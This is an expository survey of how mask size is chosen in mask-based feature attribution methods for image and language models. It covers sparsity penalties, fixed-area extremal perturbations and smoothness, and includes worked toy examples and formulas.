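# Choosing Sparsity in Mask-Based Feature Attribution for Neural Networks

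## What a mask explains and why its size must be chosen

Mask-based feature attribution methods explain a single output of a neural network. They hide parts of the input, run the network on what remains, and look for the parts that must stay visible to preserve the output. The result is a mask that assigns each region of the input a number between 0 and 1, where 1 keeps the region and 0 replaces it with something meant to be uninformative. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, where the regions are pixels or patches.

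Mask-based attribution requires choosing how much of the input the mask may keep. This share is the mask's area, and a smaller area means a sparser mask. Researchers have controlled the area in three main ways. Some penalize the mask for every region it keeps and tune the strength of the penalty. Others search for a mask at each of several fixed areas and report the smallest one that raises the output to a stated threshold. A more recent approach learns a single ordering of the regions by importance, so that the first few form a small mask and later ones enlarge it. These approaches can give different explanations of the same output, and they differ in stability and in how much computation they need.

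Feature attribution more broadly covers any method that measures how the features of an input influence a model's output. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, give pixels and text tokens as typical features, and stress that attribution does not change the model's parameters. Such a model is usually called frozen. The attribution method may run it and often computes gradients through it, but does not retrain it. By contrast, Formby, Wang and Smith (2026), in *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, train a classifier and a mask generator together, so their masks describe a network that has learned to classify masked images. A mask for a frozen model has to explain a network that may never have received a masked image as input.

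### The masked input

Write $x$ for the input, $m$ for the mask and $r$ for the reference, meaning whatever replaces a hidden region. The model then receives

$$x_m = m \odot x + (1-m) \odot r,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies region by region. A value of 1 leaves the original region in place, 0 puts the reference there, and 0.5 blends the two equally. When the reference is a blur, some methods vary the strength of the blur at each pixel instead of blending two pictures, but the two ends of the scale mean the same thing.

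A binary mask has only values of 0 or 1, so it selects a subset of the regions. Binary masks are easy to read, but searching through them is hard because even an image cut into a 7 by 7 grid has about 560 trillion subsets of squares. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, start from a binary mask and then let it take any value from 0 to 1, because a gradient method can adjust continuous values in small steps. Such masks are called soft.

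A soft mask can have a small area without selecting anything, because its area is the average of its values. If every value is 0.3 and the reference is black, the result is the whole picture, darkened, with an area of 0.3. Formby and colleagues point out that the usual penalty on the sum of the mask values allows this, and they replace it with a term that pushes the values towards 0 and 1. Suhail, Anand and Sethi (2025), in *EXP-CAM*, keep the penalty on the sum but add a second one on $|m - m^2|$, which is zero only where the mask is exactly 0 or 1.

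No reference is neutral either. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, considered an average colour, random noise and a heavy blur. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) lists more options, including black, random colours, shuffled pixels and scrambled Fourier phases. Any of these can add evidence as well as remove it. For example, a green fill can look like grass and raise the score of classes that often appear with grass, such as giraffes (Dabkowski and Gal, 2017, *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*). Black is no safer as a default. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) points out that zero, the value of black, has no physical meaning in a thermal image.

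Blur avoids hard edges but erases less. It removes fine detail and leaves a region's average colour largely intact, according to *Hide and Seek* (2026), and Dabkowski and Gal consider it weak at erasing scenes with little fine detail, such as a seashore. A generative model can instead fill the region with a plausible background. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) recommends this because simple fills produce images unlike anything in the training data. But the model can also restore the hidden object. In an example from *Inpainting Insights* (2026), it rebuilt three hidden rose hips from traces at the edge of the hidden area. Widening the area hid those traces, and the classifier's confidence dropped significantly.

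Some methods depend less on any single reference. Dabkowski and Gal used a blurred copy of the image half the time and a random colour with added noise the other half, so that their masks could not adapt to one kind of reference. *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods* (2022) averages the score over references drawn at random from the training images. Vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, allow a method to work without a reference. One setting in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI scans, suppresses the chosen patches inside the network's attention computation without replacing them.

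Any claim about the smallest mask that preserves a model's output is relative to a reference, because changing the reference can change the size of that mask. A toy model in the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) illustrates this. The model multiplies two features, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, and the input is (1, 1), so the output is 1. With (0, 0) as the reference, a mask has to keep both features to hold the output at 1. With (1, 0) as the reference, it can keep the second feature alone, since the first already has the right value in the reference.

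### Preserving the output, destroying it, or both

Let $f(x_m)$ be the model's output on the masked input, for instance its score for the class "dog". The preservation objective looks for a mask whose kept regions alone hold the score up, so it maximises $f(x_m)$. The deletion objective looks for regions whose removal brings the score down. It applies the inverted mask, which hides exactly what $m$ marks, and minimises $f(x_{1-m})$. Fong and Vedaldi introduced the two as "games" and worked mainly with deletion. A hybrid objective asks for both at once:

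$$\max_m \; f(x_m) - f(x_{1-m}).$$

Preservation and deletion can pick out very different regions. Dabkowski and Gal illustrate this with a photograph of several seals. The smallest region that was enough for the classifier to recognise a seal, with over 90 per cent confidence, was a fragment of one animal that included part of its face and whiskers. The smallest region whose removal prevented recognition was much larger, because it had to include all the evidence for seals.

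*Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports the opposite tendency, with deletion generally giving sparser explanations because removing the evidence for a class took fewer pixels than preserving it. The two observations are compatible. If an image contains several pieces of evidence that are each sufficient alone, a preservation mask can keep just one, while a deletion mask has to remove them all. Deletion needs the smaller mask when the classifier relies on several parts together, because removing any one of them is enough, whereas preservation has to keep every part. Mask size therefore partly reflects how redundant the evidence is, and the sizes of deletion and preservation masks don't measure the same thing.

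Dabkowski and Gal wanted a region that does well by both standards. Their objective is a version of the hybrid that combines the logarithm of the preserved score, a penalty on the score that remains after removal, and separate terms for area and smoothness. *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?* (2025) applies the idea beyond classifiers, to models that answer questions about pictures in free text. It optimises a single heat map jointly for deletion and insertion (preservation), and reports that the joint search simplifies the optimisation and can make it more stable.

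### Why the output alone does not settle the size

As written, none of these objectives limits the mask's size, so a mask of all ones can do well on each of them without showing which parts of the image matter. Under the preservation objective, it keeps the whole image and therefore the exact original output. Under the deletion objective, it removes the whole image and leaves only the reference, which normally destroys the output. It is therefore a good solution to the hybrid objective as well.

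Masks do drift that way in practice. Suhail and colleagues trained a small network to produce masks for a frozen image classifier. When they kept only the loss terms that match the classifier's internal activations on the masked image to those on the full one, the mask grew to nearly the whole input, as expected, since the full image matches itself perfectly. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024) notes that an earlier method called Explainer similarly tends towards masks in which every value is one if its area constraint is removed. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) warns that an unregularised masking network may learn to keep the entire image or to hide all of it, depending on the objective. Formby and colleagues argue that, for their jointly trained classifier, classification loss alone favours using as much of the image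 as possible.

The whole image does not always score highest, however. For a photograph of a porcupine, Fong and colleagues found that a mask keeping about 15 per cent of the image gave a higher class score than the full picture. In an example from Suhail and colleagues, a mask keeping about 5 per cent of an image of a dog raised the classifier's confidence from 0.26 to 0.53, which they attribute to the removal of irrelevant background. A score above the original can also have less desirable causes, which bear on whether the mask is faithful. When removing regions raises the score, an objective that rewards only the output would exclude those regions. It would still give no reason to remove a patch of empty sky that has no effect, and it would keep a patch that adds only a thousandth to the score.

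The mask's size therefore needs its own rule, and that rule affects what the reader sees. In examples from Suhail and colleagues, strong area and smoothness terms left a small discriminative patch, weaker terms let the mask cover more of a dog, and removing the area term produced something close to an outline of the whole object. From the first kind of mask alone, a reader might conclude that the classifier relies on a detail, and from the last, that it relies on the animal's full shape. Neither conclusion is safe unless the reader knows how the size was chosen.

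### Smoothing is a separate requirement

Most methods also smooth the mask, because if every mask pixel can vary freely, the search can find a fine pattern that changes the output through quirks of the network and has little to do with what the hidden regions contain. Fong and Vedaldi show a mask meant to delete a pole that instead drew sharp artifacts in the sky. One common remedy is to optimise a coarse mask and enlarge it to the size of the image. Another is to penalise total variation, the sum of squared differences between neighbouring mask values.

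Sparsity and smoothness both make a mask look tidier, but they are different properties. Consider a binary mask that keeps a 10 by 10 block of pixels well inside an image, and another that keeps 100 isolated pixels. Both have the same area, but the block has a total variation of 40, one for each pixel edge along its border, while the scattered pixels have a total variation of 400. A mask that keeps the whole image has a total variation of zero, so smoothing alone would never make a mask small. Penalizing area alone doesn't make a mask coherent either. Suhail and colleagues found that it often left disconnected speckles. *SSplain* (2025), a method for eye scans of premature infants, therefore imposes the two separately, using sparsity to narrow the explanation to the important blood-vessel pixels and smoothness to keep the marked segments connected.

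### Naming a set and ranking the regions

Explanations of this kind either identify a set of regions that are together sufficient or necessary for the output, or rank all the regions by importance. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) draws this distinction and places most learned masks in the first group. Such a mask can show whether a region matters, but not how much it matters compared with the others.

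The strictest version of the set explanation is the smallest subset of features that provably determines the prediction on its own. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026) note in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* that finding this subset is often infeasible for standard networks, because the worst case takes exponentially many verification queries, each NP-hard. Mask methods instead search by gradient under a particular reference, so a mask that passes shows only that its regions suffice when that reference fills the gaps.

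A soft mask's values differ, so they can be read as a ranking, and SSplain uses its positive values this way. This reading gets weaker as a method pushes the values towards 0 and 1, because the kept regions end up nearly tied. Zhang and McMillan (2025) state in *Beyond Output Faithfulness* that one optimised mask covers a single area size and does not order the regions at other sizes.

Masks are often compared with two older ranking methods, neither of which requires choosing how much of the image to keep. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) runs the model on many randomly masked copies of an image and scores each pixel by the average output over the masks that kept it visible. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) weights each feature map of a network's last convolutional layer by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that map, adds up the weighted maps,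 and keeps the positive part of the sum as a coarse heat map.

Petsiuk and colleagues also proposed the usual way of testing a ranking, by insertion and deletion curves. Earlier tests often compared heat maps with boxes that people drew around objects, which penalises a map for highlighting the road in a picture of a car even if the classifier relied on the road. Insertion and deletion curves are computed from the model's outputs and don't need human-drawn boxes. For an ordering that ranks $d$ regions from most to least important, let $S_k$ be the first $k$ regions. As $k$ grows from 0 to $d$, the insertion curve records the output when only $S_k$ is visible, and the deletion curve records the output when only $S_k$ is hidden. A good ordering should make the insertion curve rise early and the deletion curve fall early, so it should have a large area under the insertion curve and a small area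 under the deletion curve.

In the form that Møller and colleagues use, the area under the insertion curve is an average over sizes:

$$\mathrm{AUC}_{\mathrm{ins}} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} f(S_k),$$

with $f(S_k)$ short for the output when only $S_k$ is visible. (The area under a curve is a score for an ordering, and has nothing to do with the area of a mask.) The sum runs over $d$ masks, one of each size, and each contains the one before it. The deletion curve tests other masks, made up of whatever the ordering ranks last, so an ordering can do well on one curve and badly on the other.

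Both curves need a reference, and Petsiuk and colleagues chose a different one for each. For insertion, they reveal pixels on a blurred copy of the image, because an oval patch on a plain canvas may look like a balloon. For deletion, they paint pixels a constant colour, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings. Evaluations also change more than one pixel at a time. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, for instance, records the model's confidence after every 5 per cent of the image, and reports the first 30 per cent of steps separately to show early changes more clearly. An insertion score therefore depends on the reference and step size as well as the pixel ordering, so scores from papers with different settings are not directly comparable.

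### A four-region example

We can compare the approaches using an invented example. An image is divided into four equal regions, A, B, C and D, and a classifier gives it a score of 1.00 for some class. The table lists the class score when only the named regions are visible and the reference fills the rest.

| Regions kept | Area | Class score for each set | Best set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | nothing 0 | nothing |
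| 1 | 25% | A .50, B .20, C .20, D .05 | A |
| 2 | 50% | AB .60, AC .60, BC .80, AD .52, BD .22, CD .22 | BC |
| 3 | 75% | ABC .95, ABD .62, ACD .62, BCD .82 | ABC |
| 4 | 100% | ABCD 1.00 | ABCD |

Four regions form only sixteen sets, so checking every set finds the best mask of each size. A preservation objective with no rule about size would keep all four regions, including D, which adds .05 to the score of ABC.

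## One mask with a tuned sparsity penalty

One way to settle the size of a mask is to put a price on it. Each kept region costs a fixed amount, lambda, and the best mask is the one with the highest score after costs:

$$\max_m \; f(x_m) - \lambda \sum_i m_i .$$

For a binary mask, the sum is the number of kept regions. In the four-region example, a penalty of .10 per region removes D because D adds only .05. The table gives the net score of the best mask of each size at three penalties, with the highest score for each penalty in bold.

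| Mask | Score | Net at λ = .10 | Net at λ = .20 | Net at λ = .40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | .50 | .40 | .30 | **.10** |
| BC | .80 | .60 | **.40** | .00 |
| ABC | .95 | **.65** | .35 | −.25 |
| ABCD | 1.00 | .60 | .20 | −.60 |

The best score rises by .50 with the first region, then by .30, .15 and .05 with the next three. So the best mask is A for any lambda between .30 and .50, BC between .15 and .30, and ABC between .05 and .15. Above .50 the mask keeps no regions, and below .05 it keeps the whole image.

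Relaxing the penalty can remove regions from the mask as well as add them. As lambda falls past .30, the mask changes from A to BC, and A returns only below .15. This isn't an error, because B and C are strong as a pair and neither adds much to A. But someone who saw only the mask at .20 would not learn that A is the strongest single region.

A single penalized mask still has several advantages. It shows which regions suffice in one picture, and it takes only one optimisation. Lambda is also easy to interpret, as the score a region must add to stay in the mask. Removing any one region from the best mask would lower the score by at least lambda, and adding any one would raise it by at most lambda. If lambda is .10 and the best mask is ABC, for example, removing A would lower the score by .15, removing B or C would lower it by .35, and adding D would raise it by .05. Users also don't have to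 guess beforehand how much of an image matters, because the same lambda can give a tiny mask where one detail decides the class and a large one where the evidence is spread out.

### Fong and Vedaldi's objective

Fong and Vedaldi built the method that most later work modifies. With $m$ marking the evidence to remove, as before, their full deletion objective is

$$\min_m \; \mathbb{E}_\tau\!\left[f(x^{\tau}_{1-m})\right] + \lambda_1 \sum_u m(u) + \lambda_2 \sum_u \|\nabla m(u)\|_\beta^\beta .$$

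The first term is the probability that the classifier still gives to the class after the removal. It is averaged over random shifts $\tau$ of the image, up to three pixels, so that the mask can't rely on exact alignment with the network's quirks. The $\lambda_1$ term penalizes the area removed and is called an L1 penalty because it adds up absolute values. The $\lambda_2$ term is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighboring mask values. By default, these differences are raised to the power $\beta = 3$ instead of squared, which penalizes a gradual edge much less than a sharp one.

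The search starts from the smallest central disc whose blurring suppresses the class score by 99 per cent relative to a fully blurred image. The mask is a grid of 28 by 28 values. At each of 300 steps, the method enlarges the grid eightfold, smooths it, blurs the image wherever the mask marks it, and runs the classifier. It then computes how a small change in each of the 784 values would affect the class probability, and uses Adam, a standard gradient optimiser, to adjust them all. The area term penalises every value at the same rate, $\lambda_1$. Leaving smoothness aside, a cell stays marked only if blurring it lowers the probability enough to offset that penalty.

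The default $\lambda_1$ is $10^{-4}$, so removing all 784 cells adds a penalty of about .08. A mask that removes a tenth of the image and leaves the class probability at .10 has an objective value of about .108, even before the smoothness penalty. Erasing the entire image would give a lower value, provided the blurred image scores close to zero. At this setting, a mask must suppress the class almost completely to do well, and area mostly matters for choosing among masks that do. For locating objects, Fong and Vedaldi used $10^{-3}$, which raises the penalty for removing everything to about .78 and makes area matter much more relative to suppression.

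The smoothness penalty can easily outweigh the area penalty. With the default $\lambda_2$ of $10^{-2}$, a sharp-edged block of 10 by 10 cells incurs a penalty of .01 for its area and .40 for its border. Spreading each edge over four equal steps cuts the border penalty to about a sixteenth, so the objective favours soft edges. Small blocks are also penalised more in proportion to their area, because a 2 by 2 block has two border edges per cell, compared with 0.4 for a 10 by 10 block. This probably helps explain why Fong and Vedaldi's maps often failed to highlight very small objects, which they attributed to the area and smoothness penalties.

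The masks could still reveal things a person would not have guessed. For an image labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask marked the spoon more strongly than the jar of sauce, and blurring each by hand confirmed that the spoon had more effect on the classifier's output. The training images for that class appeared to contain more spoons than jars. In a photograph of a truck, a competing heat map highlighted the back bumper, but blurring the bumper raised the truck score from .717 to .850. Blurring a box placed according to the learned mask lowered the score sharply. The masks were learned using only blur, but across 5,000 ImageNet images, simplified binary versions also suppressed the class quickly when noise or a constant colour replaced the blur.

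### Changing the search

Gradient descent on this objective is slow and can stop at a poor local optimum. Qi, Khorram and Li (2019), in *Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients*, kept the objective and changed the search. Removing the whole image is known to destroy the score, so at each step their method, I-GOS, averages the gradient of the score at about 20 points on the straight line between the current mask and complete removal. The resulting direction reflects more than the immediate surroundings of the current mask. The penalties keep their ordinary gradients, which keep the mask from removing everything, and a line search sets the size of each step. I-GOS needed 13 steps on average and reached a lower total loss than Fong and Vedaldi's search at each of the three penalty settings they compared.

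I-GOS still controls sparsity with $\lambda_1$, which Qi and colleagues fixed for each mask resolution. The best value was 1 for their search and .01 for the older search on the same objective. This hundredfold gap is hard to explain if $\lambda_1$ measures only how much a region is worth. That interpretation holds at the exact optimum, but in practice the weight also compensates for how the optimiser behaves.

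Qi and colleagues also showed why a good deletion score can mislead. When they dropped the smoothness term from full-resolution masks on a VGG19 classifier, the area under the deletion curve improved slightly, from .0336 to .0308, but the area under the insertion curve worsened from .5246 to .3712. The masks damaged the image more effectively but were worse at finding evidence for the class. In a picture of a daddy longlegs, a mask trained without added noise may have succeeded just by breaking each leg, while one trained with noise marked the entire legs. The method also tends to fail when the classifier is wrong or its confidence in the class is below .01.

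*iGOS++* (2020) addresses this by optimising deletion and preservation together. It learns one mask for each and applies the area penalty to the two combined, so every location that either mask marks as evidence adds to the penalty. The tuned parameter is again $\lambda_1$, set to 10 for masks of 224 by 224 and to 1 for coarser ones, with the same values for every model and dataset. According to *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), a later summary by the group behind both methods, the change raised the insertion score from 66 to 73 per cent at a resolution of 7 by 7 and from 59 to 72 per cent at higher resolutions. The group also applied iGOS++ to a network that detects COVID-19 in chest X-rays. To their surprise, the heat maps sometimes highlighted characters printed on the image, whereas Grad-CAM's coarse map showed only the general chest area.

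### Changing what the penalty counts

A penalty on the sum of mask values allows a mask whose values are all small but never zero, so no region is completely hidden. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues, 2020) avoids this by penalizing the number of nonzero values, called the L0 norm. Its method, DiffMask, explains language models, so the regions are tokens (words or pieces of words), and a learned vector replaces each hidden token.

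Counting nonzero mask values is awkward for a gradient method, because a small change in a mask value usually leaves the count unchanged. DiffMask therefore samples each mask value from a "hard concrete" distribution. It draws a number between 0 and 1, stretches the range so that part of it lies below zero, and sets any negative result to exactly zero. Each mask value then has some probability of being zero, and the expected number of nonzero values changes smoothly as training adjusts these probabilities.

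DiffMask controls sparsity by limiting how much the output may change. Training minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's new output distribution is from the original, below a set limit. De Cao and colleagues set this limit at 0.5 for sentiment classification and 1 for question answering. The objective still has a lambda, but it multiplies the divergence above the limit, and training adjusts it automatically. This seems easier to justify than a penalty per token, since the user only has to decide how much the output may change. On sentiment classification, the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, went from 37.9 to 38.3 per cent with 46.3 per cent of the input tokens hidden.

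De Cao and colleagues also point out a problem with searching for the smallest sufficient input. In their toy task, a model has to decide whether a sequence contains more 8s than 1s. The smallest sufficient input is a single 8, but a model that solves the task almost perfectly must have counted both digits. Similarly, a question-answering model may return the right phrase when that phrase is all it sees, so an exact search discards the question. The model may still have used a token that can be removed, a problem they call hindsight bias. To avoid it, they train a small network to predict the gates from the model's hidden layers. Because this network learns across the whole dataset, it can't tailor a mask to one example after the fact. When they optimised the gates for each example separately, the masks resembled those of the exact search. A penalized mask optimised for one input can therefore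 correctly identify sufficient tokens while misrepresenting how the model reached its prediction.

The penalty can also measure information. Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, place the mask on a layer inside an image classifier and replace hidden activations with noise that has the same mean and variance. Their objective is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{CE} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_I ,$$

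where $\mathcal{L}_{CE}$ is the classification loss and $\mathcal{L}_I$ is an upper estimate of the information that gets through the noise. The result is a heat map in bits. In a photograph of monkeys, the faces carried up to 3 bits per pixel and a tree close to none. If a region carries zero bits, the network can make the prediction without it, though Schulz and colleagues add that the network may still use the region when there is no noise.

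The parameter $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and a larger value lets less information through. For the version that optimises a mask for each image, Schulz and colleagues tried three values of $\beta$, each ten times the last, and chose among them by how well the heat maps did on an image-degradation test. They then used that kind of test as one of three measures to compare their method with others, so their method's result on that measure partly reflects the tuning.

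The last variant applies the penalty while training a second network to produce the masks. Dabkowski and Gal trained a masking network for each of three classifiers, using 250,000 ImageNet images for each network. Once trained, the network produces a mask for a new image in one pass. The weight on the area term in the training loss controls sparsity. It doesn't need tuning for each image, but changing it means training the network again, and the trade-off holds on average over the training images, with no guarantee for any one of them. Mask size also varied with the classifier. The regions for AlexNet were slightly larger, possibly because a weaker classifier needs more evidence.

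Masking networks also differ in whether they receive the class to explain. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* doesn't give its masking network the correct label, since users often want an explanation for an image whose label they don't know.

### Sizes that no price can reach

Suppose BC scores .70 in the example instead of .80, and everything else stays the same. BC is still the best pair, but no lambda selects it. Going from A to BC adds .20 to the score, so BC beats A only if lambda is below .20. Going from BC to ABC adds .25, so BC beats ABC only if lambda is above .25, and no lambda meets both conditions. As lambda falls, the best mask changes from A directly to ABC at .225, where both have a net score of .275 and BC has .25.

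No lambda returns a size whose best score lies below the upper concave envelope of the plot of best score against size. The envelope has the shape of a string pulled tight over the top of the points. For a given lambda, all points with the same net score lie on a straight line with slope lambda, and maximising the net score means raising that line until it last touches the plot, which can happen only on the envelope. With BC at .70, the envelope runs straight from A to ABC and passes over size two at .725, so BC lies below it. The same argument applies to soft masks, whose area varies continuously. A size can fall below the envelope when regions raise the score more together than separately. If a classifier hardly responds to one part of an object but responds strongly to two, no lambda will return the best single part.

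Qi and colleagues describe the penalties as equivalent to upper limits on area and total variation. That equivalence is only guaranteed when the whole problem is convex, and a deep network's output isn't. In the modified example, a limit of two regions selects BC, but no value of lambda does. Adjusting lambda automatically doesn't fix this. Suppose the score must reach .70, and an exact search adjusts lambda for a single image to meet that requirement. A scores too low and ABC scores higher than necessary, so the search would switch between them and never select BC.

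Practical searches are approximate and may still return BC. With a penalty of .30 per region, a search that starts with all four regions and removes one at a time will drop D, then A. It will then stop, because dropping B or C would lower the score by .50, more than the .30 penalty it would remove. It returns BC only because of where it started, even though BC has a net score of .10 and A alone has .20.

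Which sizes no lambda can select also depends on the scale of the output. Dabkowski and Gal's objective uses the logarithm of the preserved score. On that scale, going from A to BC adds $\ln(.70/.50) \approx .336$, and going from BC to ABC adds $\ln(.95/.70) \approx .305$. BC is therefore optimal for any lambda between those two numbers, although no lambda selected it on the earlier scale with the same model and masks.

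### Output, area and smoothness have no common unit

This dependence on scale is part of a wider objection. The objective adds a class score, the mask's area and its roughness, but nothing in the problem determines their relative weights. The effect of a given lambda also depends on details unrelated to the model. For example, if the area term is a sum over cells, refining a mask from 28 by 28 to 224 by 224 multiplies the penalty for the same part of the image by 64. *iGOS++* acknowledges that fixing the area makes this balancing problem easier.

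Schulz and colleagues come closest to a common unit, since classification loss and information can both be expressed in bits, but they still have to choose $\beta$. Their information term sums contributions from every position and channel of the layer, and is usually several orders of magnitude larger than the classification loss. They therefore divide $\beta$ by the number of values in the layer, $k$, and settle on $10/k$. At $1000/k$ and above, the mask discards everything and the probability of the correct class drops to zero.

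Karimzadeh, Alonso and colleagues (2025), in *Extremal Contours*, accept that the exchange rate is a user preference and propose a rule for setting it. They replace the grid of mask values with a smooth closed outline that takes only 13 parameters in its standard form. The outline should enclose a region that preserves the classifier's internal representation of the image, and whose removal changes it. The weight on area varies during the search:

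$$\lambda_a = \min\left(5, \frac{1}{1-c}\right),$$

where $c$ is the cosine similarity between the representations of the original image and the preserved region. The weight is 1 when the two are unrelated ($c = 0$), 2 at a similarity of .5, and 5 from .8 upwards. Area therefore costs little while the mask still fails to preserve the representation, and more once it succeeds. (Karimzadeh and colleagues write that the weight increases as the representations diverge, but their formula does the opposite, and the formula fits their stated aim of enforcing compactness only after the mask preserves the representation.)

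The rule removes the need to tune a penalty weight for each image, and it may also allow mask sizes that no constant weight would select. With a constant weight, a mask inside a dent is unstable because each bit of growth makes the next more worthwhile. A weight that rises with the similarity can stop this growth partway. This follows from the formula below the cap of 5, but Karimzadeh and colleagues did not test it.

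The shape of the formula and the cap still encode that preference, however. Karimzadeh and colleagues report good results across image types, but their experiments, on 100 ImageNet and 100 COCO images, compare the whole method with other methods and don't test the adaptive weight against a constant one. The results are also mixed. On ImageNet with a standard ResNet-50, an earlier method that fixes the area put a larger share of its attribution inside the annotated object than the contour method did, .806 against .779. With DINO, a network trained without labels, the contour method scored higher, .814 against .758. The confidence intervals overlap in both cases.

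Formby and colleagues instead specify how the values in a mask should be distributed. They fit a beta distribution, one of a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1, to the values in each mask and penalize its divergence from a target with parameters 0.2 and 0.5. Most of the target's weight lies near 0 and 1, and its mean is about 0.29. These two parameters control sparsity, and Formby and colleagues used the same pair for all their tasks, with equal weight on every loss term. Without the penalty, the masks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, turned almost uniformly white, and the area under the insertion curve fell from 61 to 27 per cent. The penalty only encourages masks to match the target, and the average mask value on a sample of 500 ImageNet images was around 0.5.

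The setting transferred poorly to medical images with large black backgrounds. In ultrasound scans of the abdomen and pelvis, the background alone largely satisfied the sparsity term, and the mask often kept the central part of the scan almost whole. Formby and colleagues conclude that sparsity may need tuning for each task. They also suggest that the task may have been too easy to give the mask generator a strong enough signal to learn from; an ordinary classifier already reached 95.8 per cent accuracy on these scans.

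A sparsity target for the whole image counts empty black background towards the quota of hidden pixels, so the same setting is stricter for a scan that fills the frame than for one surrounded by black. A penalty for each region kept visible would not have quite this problem. Background that contributes nothing to the score is hidden at any positive penalty, and each part of the scan is still kept only if it adds enough to the score to outweigh its penalty.

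## Fixing the area and keeping the smallest sufficient mask

Instead of putting a price on each region, a user can state how much of the input the mask may keep. Fong and colleagues proposed this because the terms of a penalized objective have no common unit, which leaves no clear way to compare masks found with different weights. For each area $a$, their method looks for the best mask of that size:

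$$m_a = \underset{m \in \mathcal{M},\; \text{area}(m) = a}{\arg\max} \; f(x_m),$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is a set of sufficiently smooth masks. The user also sets a threshold $f_0$, such as a fraction of the original output, and the method reports the smallest area whose best mask reaches it:

$$a^* = \min \{a : f(x_{m_a}) \ge f_0\}.$$

The mask at $a^*$ is the extremal mask. Fong and colleagues call the method extremal perturbations.

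In the four-region example, the best masks of sizes one to four score .50, .80, .95 and 1.00. A threshold of .75 selects BC, because no single region reaches it, and a threshold of .90 selects ABC. If BC scored .70 instead of .80, it would lie below the line from A to ABC, so no lambda would select it. A threshold of .70 would still select BC, because the search compares it only with other pairs.

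The scale of the output also matters less. Taking the logarithm of the score changed which mask sizes a penalty could select. When the area is fixed, it changes nothing as long as the user also takes the logarithm of the threshold, because the best mask of each size stays the same and the same masks pass the threshold.

### Holding the area fixed

A gradient search needs soft masks, and a limit on the average mask value would allow a uniform grey mask. Counting the values close to 1 would avoid that, but the count needs its own tunable definition of "close". Fong and colleagues instead sort the mask values from lowest to highest and compare them with a target vector $r_a$, which has zeros for the share to hide followed by ones for the share to keep:

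$$R_a(m) = \|\text{sort}(m) - r_a\|^2 .$$

Suppose the target area is two regions out of four, and the mask values for regions A, B, C and D are .9, .6, .3 and .2. The loss sorts these values into .2, .3, .6 and .9 and compares them with 0, 0, 1 and 1. The squared differences add up to .30. A mask with .5 everywhere has the same average but a loss of 1.00. The sorted loss therefore pushes the two highest values towards 1 and the others towards 0, whichever regions they belong to.

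The search then maximises $f(x_m) - \lambda R_a(m)$, which again includes a lambda. *Saliency As A Schedule Intuitive Image Attribution* objects that all popular mask methods have a size term like this, whose weight users must balance against the main loss and tune to the dataset. But unlike the earlier lambda, this one enforces a size that the user has already chosen. Once a mask has exactly that size, $R_a(m)$ is zero and lambda has no effect on the mask's score.

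In the example, the exact value of lambda matters little once it is large enough. With a target of two regions, a binary mask with one region too many or too few has a loss of 1. ABC scores .15 higher than BC but incurs a penalty of lambda, so BC is selected at any lambda above .15. With a target of one region, A is selected at any lambda above .30. Weights of .31 and 300 therefore select the same binary masks at every target size. Fong and colleagues make lambda as large as is numerically feasible and compare it to a logarithmic barrier, a standard way to keep an optimiser within a constraint.

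Soft masks satisfy the constraint only approximately. Giving a hidden region a small mask value $\varepsilon$ adds $\lambda\varepsilon^2$ to the penalty, so if the score rises by $g$ per unit of mask, the best $\varepsilon$ is $g/(2\lambda)$. For $g = 10$ and $\lambda = 1{,}200$, this is about .004, too small to change how anyone reads the mask.

Lambda's schedule can still affect which mask the search finds, although its final value should hardly matter. A large weight early on pushes down the mask values that rank low before the score has had much influence on the ranking. Fong and colleagues start at 300 and double the weight after one third and two thirds of the steps, ending at 1,200. For masks over the channels of an internal layer, they instead raise it steadily from 0 to 1,500 during the first half of the search.

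### Smoothness without a second penalty

The method also removes the smoothness penalty by building masks that cannot change abruptly. The optimiser adjusts a coarse auxiliary mask $\bar m$, and a kernel $k$ spreads each value of $\bar m$ over the surrounding pixels. The kernel is a small disc that is flat in the middle and fades towards its edge.

Ordinary smoothing would average the overlapping discs, which weakens isolated values. Take a row of auxiliary values 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 and a kernel with weight 1 at the centre and .5 on either side. Averaging gives 0, .25, .5, .25, 0, so no pixel is fully visible any more. Fong and colleagues take the maximum instead:

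$$m(u) = \max_v \; k(u-v)\,\bar m(v).$$

This operation, called max-convolution, gives 0, .5, 1, .5, 0. A value of 1 stays at 1, no value exceeds 1, and the mask never changes faster than the kernel does. A strict maximum would send the gradient for each pixel to only one auxiliary value, so the method uses a weighted average that gives heavy weight to the largest one.

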